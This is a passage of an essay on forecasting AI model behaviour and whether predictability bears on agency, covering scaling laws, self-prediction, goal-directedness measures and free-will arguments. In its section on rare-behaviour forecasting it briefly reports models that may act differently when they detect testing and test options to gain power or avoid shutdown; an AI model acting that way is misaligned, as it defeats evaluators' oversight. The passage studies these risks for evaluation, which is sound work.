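Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, point out that the curves for real models bend away from the log-linear approximation, and they add terms to allow for this. On one family of models, their forecasts for held-out cases were off by 5.89 per cent on average. The error was 10.22 per cent for versions trained on data without duplicates.

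The forecast also depends on how carefully researchers train the small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of one with 268 million. Before each run, a researcher chooses settings such as how far to move the weights at each step. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no usable law. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, but it was reliable only near the data. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed for small models but diverged for much larger ones, because the estimates of the floor *E* varied widely.

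A forecast of average loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how performance on each changed as loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The details of a test could affect the trend as much as the skill being tested. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer choices.

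Smooth improvement in one quantity can produce a jump in another. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. If its success at each step rises to 99 per cent, it completes the task 61 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no success and then what looked like a sudden new skill. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks get worse with scale while the average over many tasks improves smoothly.

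Some researchers are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that they could forecast accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the amount of computation used in training, if they kept the ratio of data to weights fixed. In tests on models with up to 17 billion weights, this worked better than forecasting the loss first and then using it to forecast accuracy. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), however, forecasts of how often a model would solve problems were useful only if the small models they were based on had used at least about a hundredth of that model's computing power.

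The two results are compatible. A developer who keeps her method fixed and doesn't look too far ahead can forecast scores on many standard tests, but she can't assume that the next skill she cares about will be predictable. Each forecast is also an average, so she can't use it to predict how the model will answer a particular question.

### Single questions, and models that predict themselves

In 2025, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated about 16,000 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one demands. They used a model's results on these questions to profile its abilities, and used the ratings to predict whether it would answer each new question correctly. Their predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model.

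The base rate here is the accuracy of always predicting a correct answer, so 88 per cent is less impressive for a model that gets most questions right. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right. If it predicts success on a sum, we also know what the model will answer, but there are countless ways to get a history question wrong, and a prediction of failure doesn't identify which one the model will give. Still, the method is a forecast and running the model is not, because the method uses short descriptions of the model and the question, and it covers questions that nobody has put to the model.

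A model might also be able to forecast its own behaviour. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider with the same evidence can. They gave models prompts such as the beginning of a list and recorded the continuations. Then they trained each model to answer questions about its own hypothetical output, such as what the second letter would be, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If only the evidence in the training examples mattered, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself, especially if the second was more capable.

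Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When Binder's team changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself also shifted towards the new behaviour, although the team had not trained it on any new predictions. But the models' advantage in predicting themselves held only for simple tasks, and they couldn't predict features of longer writing, such as a story.

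One explanation is that the model partly computes the answer it would have given and then reports a feature of it. This would be a quick form of running the model and would explain why the advantage disappears when the output is long. A model may also learn facts about itself more easily because its weights already produce the behaviour. Neither explanation requires anything like a person's awareness of her own intentions.

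In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found evidence against self-knowledge in models. They asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to those sentences and words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of another model with very similar knowledge. This doesn't strictly conflict with the result from Binder's team, because that team had trained its models to predict themselves and Song's team had not.

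At the end of 2025, Casey Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can predict if they will succeed at a task before they try it. Most did better than chance, but all were overconfident, so developers can't yet replace their own tests with a model's account of what it would do. If they could, that would be no more evidence against the model's agency than List's ability to predict his own order is evidence against his.

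### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether her model will ever give a customer's password to a stranger. She runs 1,000 independent tests, and it never does. If the true rate of failure is *p*, the chance of getting this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. She can reasonably rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely:

- (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
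- *p* = 0.003

Her perfect record is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even this calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. A thousand versions of the same ten questions would not be independent. Customers may write in languages she didn't try, and thieves will look for wording she didn't think of. A model may also behave differently when the prompt contains signs that it is being tested. The calculation doesn't cover any of these cases, however many tests she runs.

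A developer who can see the model's probabilities can learn more from each test. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 tests, but she can still calculate its probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that the model would produce an unwanted behaviour in response to each prompt. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows.

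They found that it often rises in a regular way. Suppose the highest probability among 100 prompts is 10⁻⁶, and among 1,000 prompts it is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
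| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

In this example, the developer would have good reason to expect trouble even though she had never seen the behaviour. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. They also gave a model system prompts for many kinds of job and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. In this test, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared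 with 0.12 for a simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were one in 150 or one in 9,000. Such a forecast is still a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise have only a series of tests without failures. Even a rare behaviour becomes more likely to appear over many prompts. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent.

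But Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, so the method has the same weakness as the password test. They acknowledge this and add that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the sample size, while popular models receive billions of requests.

AI models still sometimes behave in ways their developers did not foresee. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on such behaviour by OpenAI's agents in July.

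### "It only computes" and "it surprised its makers"

People draw opposite conclusions about agency from facts like these. Some say a language model can't be an agent because it only computes its output from its weights and prompt or, more specifically, because it only predicts the next token. Others say a program that does things its makers never expected must have a will of its own.

The first argument is right about the mechanism. But if a computation could never be acting for reasons, John wouldn't have chosen his breakfast either, at least in the deterministic world of the story. Anyone who treats the model differently has to name a difference between it and John, and the fact that it computes isn't one. Predicting the next token can also be demanding. To continue the record of a chess game between two strong players, for example, a program has to come up with strong moves. A description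 of the task a program was trained on therefore leaves open what goes on inside it, though the chess example doesn't show that the program wants to win.

The second argument has the same fault as Wolfram's account of freedom, since makers can be surprised for reasons that have nothing to do with agency. A bug in a payroll program can surprise the program's makers, but nobody concludes that the program has a will. A model gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" eight times in a thousand because of how a server added up its numbers. A skill that seems to appear suddenly may have improved smoothly without anyone measuring it in the right way.

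If a model meets an obstacle and finds a route to its assigned goal that no one had thought of, that is some evidence of agency. But the evidence comes from how well the route serves the goal, and it would be just as strong if an engineer had predicted the route.

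## When successful prediction is evidence of agency

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for nearly the opposite of premise 2, which treats a successful prediction as evidence that a system does not choose. Some systems are easy to predict if we ask what they want and know, and very hard to predict in any other way. Dennett thought that success in predicting them this way is what entitles us to say that they want and know things. He introduced the idea in 1971 with the example of a chess computer, whose moves an opponent can predict in three ways.

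### Three predictions of one move

Suppose a chess computer can give checkmate by moving its rook to the last row. A physicist could measure the charge in every circuit and use the laws of physics to calculate which move will appear on the screen. Dennett called this the physical stance, and it would take her far longer than the game. A programmer who has the program can take the design stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour from how its makers designed it to work. He might find that the program scores the position after every legal move and picks the move with the highest score, and then work out on paper that the rook move scores highest. A spectator who knows nothing about computers can take the intentional stance. She credits the machine with a desire to win and knowledge of the position, asks what would be rational for it to do, and predicts the rook move in a few seconds.

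The three predictions can also differ. If a bug makes the program overlook rook moves to the last row, the programmer will correctly predict some other move and the spectator will be wrong. If a chip burns out, only the physicist can work out what happens next. But the spectator's prediction also holds for a different program, or for a human grandmaster in the same position, while the physicist and the programmer would have to start again. Game theorists who predict prices from an equilibrium also take the intentional stance.

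### Definition or indicator

Dennett used this kind of success to define an intentional system, which is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted by List). Lancaster University's course notes, *The Intentional Stance*, conclude that good chess computers qualify, and that whether they "really" have beliefs is not the issue.

The word "usefully" stops the definition from covering everything. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if we say a stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's physics gives us the whole path directly.

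Laplace's ideal intellect is a harder case, because it could predict people from physics alone, without considering what they want. If the intentional stance is useful only to predictors who can't do the physics, agency seems to depend on our ignorance. Dennett answered in 1981 with a story about Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and voice as he phones in an order for shares. He argued that they would still miss something real unless they saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, because they too would have been ways of ordering the shares.

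List keeps Dennett's test but treats success as an indicator of agency, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive. The licence doesn't give its holder the ability, and some people can drive without one. On this view, the test can mislead us. An audience can predict a marionette's behaviour fairly well from what its character wants, although the only agent on the stage is the puppeteer. List can say that the audience has misleading evidence, whereas Dennett would presumably have to argue that the predictions are not useful or numerous enough.

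List's account of free will has three conditions:

- intentional agency: the system acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires
- alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from
- causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does

List checks each condition by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that the system meets it. We assume alternatives when we explain a choice. For example, a political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter faced several parties, compared them and picked one. (Incompatibilists deny that such alternatives are real in a deterministic world.) Martin Luther allegedly said "I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticism, but List thinks that even Luther had an alternative. He could have renounced it by abandoning his values,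 in List's view, though he was not prepared to do so.

List illustrates causal control with the example of raising his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. The intention is the difference-making cause if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would also have raised his arm with it in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain cells is too detailed to be the difference-making cause, because he would have raised his arm even if a few of them had been in a different state.

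A thermostat also seems to meet the conditions, since we can say that it "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" 20 degrees and "chooses" to turn on the heating. List thinks this over-interprets the thermostat, because "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating" explains its behaviour just as well. He takes the same view of a simple chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. He grants in a footnote that if we can state this rule only by mentioning the scores the program gives to moves, we may not have avoided talk of choice.

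List adds that if a system is too complex for anyone to explain without referring to goals, we may be justified in treating it as a choosing agent. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, an example from Orseau and colleagues, fits this description. It plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. Complexity alone can't be enough, however, because the weather is also complex and attributing goals to it doesn't improve forecasts.

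### How much a goal explains

Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side, and we give a probability of 90 per cent to its going toward the cheese. Someone with no theory gives each side 50 per cent. When the mouse goes toward the cheese, our probability was 1.8 times theirs, which is a gain of log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. When it goes the other way, ours was only 0.2 times theirs, a loss of 2.32 bits. If we are right 90 per cent of the time, our average gain is:

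0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits per choice

The gains accumulate over repeated trials. If the mouse goes toward the cheese in 18 of 20 trials, that record is 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,570, times as probable under our hypothesis as under coin tossing.

It is easy to do better than coin tossing, though. If the cheese was on the right in most of the trials, "it nearly always turns right" may predict the mouse equally well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare goals with mechanical rules. They steered a triangle around a simulated maze that contained four coloured balloons. Their "agent" hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some mistakes. Their "device" hypothesis is that it reacts to whatever is directly in front of it and to its own last move, again with some mistakes. Both start with a probability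 of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it needed only 36, because that balloon was so hard to reach. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. They also favoured the device hypothesis when the triangle followed the walls, since a simple rule for turning at walls explained the path.

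The four balloons were the only goals on the list, so a triangle whose goal was to follow walls could never have counted as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such choices, and they call their probability subjective because it reflects what the observer knows and assumes. They think a thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a device.

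MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a score. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the amount by which the best goal-based prediction improves on random guessing:

MEG = max over π of the average of [log π(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *d* is the system's decision, *s* is what it observes and *n* is the number of options. Each π is a model of a system that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, π gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is how well the option is expected to serve the goal. If β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes more likely.

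In their example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and *U* is +1 with cheese and −1 without. The model that fits best makes the cheese side four times as probable as the other, so e^(2β) = 4 and β = 0.69. The score is then:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

This figure uses natural logarithms and equals 0.28 bits. A mouse that went toward the cheese 90 per cent of the time would score 0.53 bits, the gain calculated above, and one that always did would score 1 bit.

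A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score a full bit, because it would be just as unlikely to do so by accident. A system can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect, and it scores less for an easy goal than for a difficult one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would have ended there anyway.

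The score also depends on which goals we consider. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative. Rajcic and Søgaard raise broader doubts in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They argue that behavioural measures have problems with coarse or underspecified goals and with several agents at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when a program books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, but the paper still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work for mathematicians.

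### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

These measures score predictions of single moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, describes a case where we can predict the result but not the moves. He believes that the former world champion Garry Kasparov plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. But Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the difference from their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for either player, the best one he could find. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he expects him to beat Mr. G.

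The chess rating system quantifies such expectations. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91 per cent, of the available points. The formula uses only the two ratings, not the moves. This works because a strong player can win in many ways. If Mr. G defends well on one side of the board, Kasparov will look for a weakness on the other, so we can be confident that he will win even if we are unsure how.

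One reader in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that the same is true of coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of a large number of tosses will be heads, and a coin has no intelligence. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* suggests a difference by comparing Kasparov to a pinball machine. If we know the odds for every bounce, we can prove the ball will reach the bottom. But the commenter argues that even if we knew the odds for each of Kasparov's choices, we could not predict the result without knowing that he is trying to win.

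This is true of the odds a weak player could supply. If Kasparov picked his moves at random from Yudkowsky's guesses, he would lose. But someone with the correct odds for every possible position could simulate a thousand games and count Kasparov's wins without knowing his goal. So the goal is not strictly necessary for the prediction, but knowing that he is trying to win removes the need for an impossibly large table of odds.

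The sentence is also more useful than the table if the rules change. In a version of chess where the first player to lose all his pieces wins, we would expect Kasparov to start giving his pieces away. A coin, by contrast, will come up heads half the time regardless of how people bet.

### Changing the reasons

The digger wasp is the standard warning against inferring a goal from sensible behaviour. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in, as if to check that everything is in order, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The hypothesis that she wants a safe, well-stocked nest predicts every step. But when the nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. He did this forty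 times, and she repeated the inspection each time.

Philosophers have used the story for decades as an example of a mechanical routine that looks intelligent. In 2013 Fred Keijzer pointed out that they usually leave out part of Fabre's report. In another colony, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Real wasps may therefore be more flexible than the story suggests, but we know this only because Fabre interfered with the wasps in both colonies.

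Psychologists use a similar method to separate habits from actions that aim at a result. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave the rats more pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it much less than rats that had also been made ill, but not soon after eating pellets. The lever delivered no pellets during this test, so new pellets could not have taught the rats to press less. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Before the illness, an observer could have predicted the next press equally well for rats with shorter or longer training. Only changing the value of the pellets showed which rats had been pressing to get them.

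In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* criticises the comparison of agents and devices because it considers only what a system actually does, and could therefore count the rock as an agent.

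In their own example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. Its chance is then 0.70 if it tries to go left and 0.30 if it tries to go right, even though the cheese is still probably on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice should therefore try to go left, while a mouse with a habit of running to the right would keep doing so.

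The same test works for a robot that has delivered parcels along the same route every day. The robot must be able to get information about each change, since otherwise its failure to adapt would show only that it lacked that information.

| What we change | If it aims to deliver the parcel | If it repeats a route |
|---|---|---|
| The goal: the parcel has a new address | goes to the new address | goes to the old one |
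| The information: a message reports that the bridge is closed | takes another road from the start | drives to the bridge |
| The obstacles: a van blocks the lane | finds a way round | stops behind the van |

An engineer who expected these changes could have written a rule for each one, so the robot's response to changes that nobody prepared it for is better evidence of agency. Each prediction in the middle column comes from asking what the robot would have reason to do. If they all come true, the robot is as predictable as before, but its predictability is now evidence of agency.

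By this standard a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by rewards, which adapt during training but not afterwards. Language models are harder to classify because a model with fixed weights can still change its plan when the prompt contains new information.

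Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to how well the model did. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. So the model's behaviour mostly changed when its reasons for acting changed, but it still sometimes went for the key when it had no reason to. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

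A system can also fail such a test because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's results with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate instrument. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model measures well enough to average 17, and its towers actually average 16. It scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its skill allows. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

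### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any test of this kind, though he said it had the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers list every conversation of up to an hour that a person could have with it, and choose a sensible reply for every point in each one. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. If someone tells it that the restaurant has closed, it will suggest another, because the programmers stored a reply for that case.

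Nobody could build such a machine. Even if people could say only ten things at each turn, a list of all eighty-turn conversations would need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Still, the example shows that the test by changed reasons is not a definition of agency, at least if we look only at behaviour. As List's view allows, a good forecast from the intentional stance would be misleading evidence about this machine. The reasons behind its replies are the programmers', and we would find those reasons by asking, as Kenton and colleagues do, how the system came to be.

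We could also change something inside the machine. If List came to believe that the kitchen had run out of tonic water, that one belief would affect what he ordered, what he told his friends and whether he complained to the waiter. In Block's machine, each reply is a separate entry, so changing one entry would change only one reply in one conversation. Nothing in the machine functions as a belief about the tonic water, so the machine fails List's condition of causal control.

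Arghal and colleagues trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred, but it usually placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their real positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading sensibly for a goal whose position it had represented wrongly. Chance could explain some of the agreement, though, because in an open maze two of the four directions often lead toward the goal.

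If the internal map guides the model's moves, changing the map should change the moves. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer where they had decoded the map had no effect, so they could not establish that the decoded map guided the model.

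## Arguments that prediction does threaten agency

A forecast based on someone's goals may be evidence that she has them, but many people still feel that a perfect forecast would leave her nothing to choose. Some arguments behind this feeling are about prediction itself, while others are about determinism or how a predictor might use their knowledge. Arguments in the second group could succeed without supporting premise 2.

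### Agency as the observer's ignorance

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that agency is often just what we see when we can't explain or predict something. When a program misbehaves, its user may sense something hostile and swear at it, while the programmer who wrote the code sees a bug. Video game characters look clever until the player learns their routines. The post adds that nurses learn to see difficult patients as algorithms to debug, not as people to be angry with.

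These reports describe feelings, but they suggest an argument. The user and the programmer are looking at the same program, but only the user, who understands it less, sees an agent. The agency he sees seems to come from his ignorance, so an observer who understood us as well as the programmer understands the code would see no agents. In the discussion below the post, its author accepts this conclusion, holding that agency is relative to the observer and that a superintelligence would see none in us.

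One commenter objects that most people don't see the results of dice and coins as the work of an agent, though some gamblers may. The post had partly anticipated this. Expecting a die to be random is itself a prediction, whereas someone who keeps failing to escape a tornado can't make a useful prediction and may feel that it is hunting him. But another commenter replies that if a tornado really followed a man whatever he tried, this would be evidence that something was steering it. In that case, the improbable pattern suggests a purpose, rather than the man's ignorance.

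A competitive player of the fighting game Brawl supported the post with his own experience. Once he had learned his friends' habits, he could provoke a reaction and punish it every time, and it felt like playing against the computer. Then the best player in his state reviewed a recording with him and told him that he played like a robot too. One reply is that these players were predictably *wrong*. If the expert had foreseen a series of good moves and understood the thinking behind them, he probably would not have called the player a robot. The friends kept making the same move after it had stopped working, which would be a flaw in their play even if nobody had noticed the pattern.

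The post is better supported as a claim about psychology. In 2010 Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to attribute minds to them. Volunteers also attributed more of a mind to gadgets that the researchers described as unpredictable. In 2011 Jeffrey Ebert and Daniel Wegner asked people to perform either a random or a fixed sequence of actions, and those who acted randomly felt they had chosen more freely. People who watched animated figures also judged the random ones to be freer, even when the randomness came largely from the figures' surroundings.

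So people treat unpredictability as a sign of will, and Ebert and Wegner's second result shows that they can be wrong to do so. Waytz's team also found that thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This suggests that when other explanations fail, people attribute a mind to something because doing so helps them predict it. If that is right, agency can't simply be what is left over when prediction fails.

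*The Ammann Hypothesis*, which credits the idea to Nora Ammann, suggests that we could feel free partly because we are hard for ourselves to predict. The best predictor of a process can be much more complex than the process itself, so a fox may need a larger brain than the hare it is chasing. In the post's example, a machine switches at random between two hidden states, and an observer has to count the 0s since the last 1 to predict its output as well as possible. A brain that tries to predict itself may face the same difficulty, and its owner may experience the remaining uncertainty as a mysterious force that chooses. But being hard to predict doesn't show that something can choose, since the two-state machine is also hard to predict and has no options to choose between.

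### A machine that foretells everything

List's friends predict one feature of one order. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) considers a machine that could predict all your choices in detail. You might not mind if it gave a 70 per cent chance that you would move to Berlin, but you might mind a great deal if it printed the letter you were going to write to your brother, including every joke, an hour before you thought of writing it.

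Aaronson distinguishes strong compatibilism, which holds that you would still be free if this machine existed, from weak compatibilism, which reconciles freedom with deterministic laws but not with the machine. He leans towards the weak kind. In *I tend to see Knightian unpredictability as a necessary condition*, an online discussion of the essay, a comment that appears to be his says that he needn't care about causal determination until someone turns it into actual predictions. This is close to premise 2, since it treats prediction itself, rather than determinism, as the threat to freedom. According to Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, he also proposed a variation on the Turing test, the Prediction Game, to give free will a testable definition.

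Aaronson argues that chance alone wouldn't make a choice free, since radioactive atoms decay by chance with known odds and nobody thinks they are free. He looks instead for "Knightian freedom", named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, the chance of drawing red is one half. You could also say "one half" for an urn that a stranger had filled without telling you how, but that number would only reflect your ignorance of what's inside. A choice has Knightian freedom only if no machine could find reliable odds for it.

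Aaronson speculates that some quantum states, called "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the early universe, though nobody knows whether they exist. It is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state exactly, so no scanner could record freebits in advance. Science News' *Finding a quantum way to make free will possible* describes how a freebit could slightly alter the signal in a brain cell, and how chaotic activity in the brain could amplify the difference until it affects a decision.

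If freebits can influence what a person chooses, they could also influence the path of a storm, which makes no choices. Aaronson can answer that he considers this kind of unpredictability necessary for free will, not sufficient. Dennett's question of whether a given kind of free will is "worth wanting" is harder to answer. If a freebit tips you into writing the letter, your brother had nothing to do with it. Aaronson fairly replies that the truth doesn't depend on what we want. But the objection isn't only about what we want, because a particle left over from the early universe isn't one of your reasons, and it is hard to see how it could make the letter more your own.

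Suppose instead that the machine gets the letter right because it contains a detailed model of how you feel about your brother. If he had insulted you that morning, both you and the machine would have produced a different letter. You are still an agent by the definition used here. If Krumm and Müller's conjecture is true, the machine may have to contain something very like you. But part of Aaronson's worry remains, because the machine's owner could run the model many times, changing what your brother says, until it prints the letter she wants.

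Clech has a different reason for thinking that an exact forecast takes something away from agency. In Clech's view, an act is fully substantive only if it is the event that first selects one of several open courses. If a predictor connected to the situation already has the exact answer, the act only carries out a selection already made. A forecast completely cut off from the situation does not have this effect.

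Suppose a courier brings a correct forecast in a sealed envelope from another continent into your kitchen, where you could open it but don't. On this view, your decision to write the letter is then no longer a substantive act, even though nothing about you has changed. Clech argues that we can't keep all three of these claims: that the act comes first, that a device with no effect on you can't change your act's status, and that somebody could use an exact predictor in this way. The first seems the easiest to give up, because a novelist is still the author of her book's last sentence even if an editor who knows her well guesses it before she has thought of it.

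### Arguments that need no predictor

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the consequence argument its best-known form in 1983. Applied to List's drink, it runs:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before List was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that he orders tonic water tonight.
2. Nobody has any choice about that past state.
3. Nobody has any choice about the laws of nature.
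4. Nobody has any choice about what follows from facts that nobody has any choice about.
5. So if determinism is true, List has no choice about ordering tonic water.

No step in the argument involves a predictor, so, as with Hoefer's demon, it doesn't matter whether anyone can do the calculation. And if determinism is false, the argument doesn't apply to List, however often his friends predict him correctly. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't support the claim that prediction excludes choice.

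In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the principle in step 4 of the argument. In their example, you have a coin in your pocket and don't toss it. You have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because you couldn't have made sure that it would, and the same is true of tails. But together these facts entail that it lands neither way, and you do have a choice about that, because you could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by giving "no choice" a stricter meaning.

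David Lewis objected to step 3 in 1981. In a deterministic world, if List had ordered wine, the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, for example by throwing a glass faster than light. He claimed only that List could have done something such that, if he had done it, some law would have failed slightly beforehand. Incompatibilists find this ability hardly more credible than the ability to break a law, but the two are different, and the argument has to rule out both.

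List replies that a system can be deterministic at a lower level, such as that of brain cells, and still have alternatives at the level of agency. Six different states of a person's brain cells might all amount to the same state of mind, with five leading to an order of tonic water and one to tap water. Only one order is possible given the exact state of the brain, but two are possible given the state of mind. List holds that choices belong to the level of states of mind, because we explain what agents do by what they believe and want.

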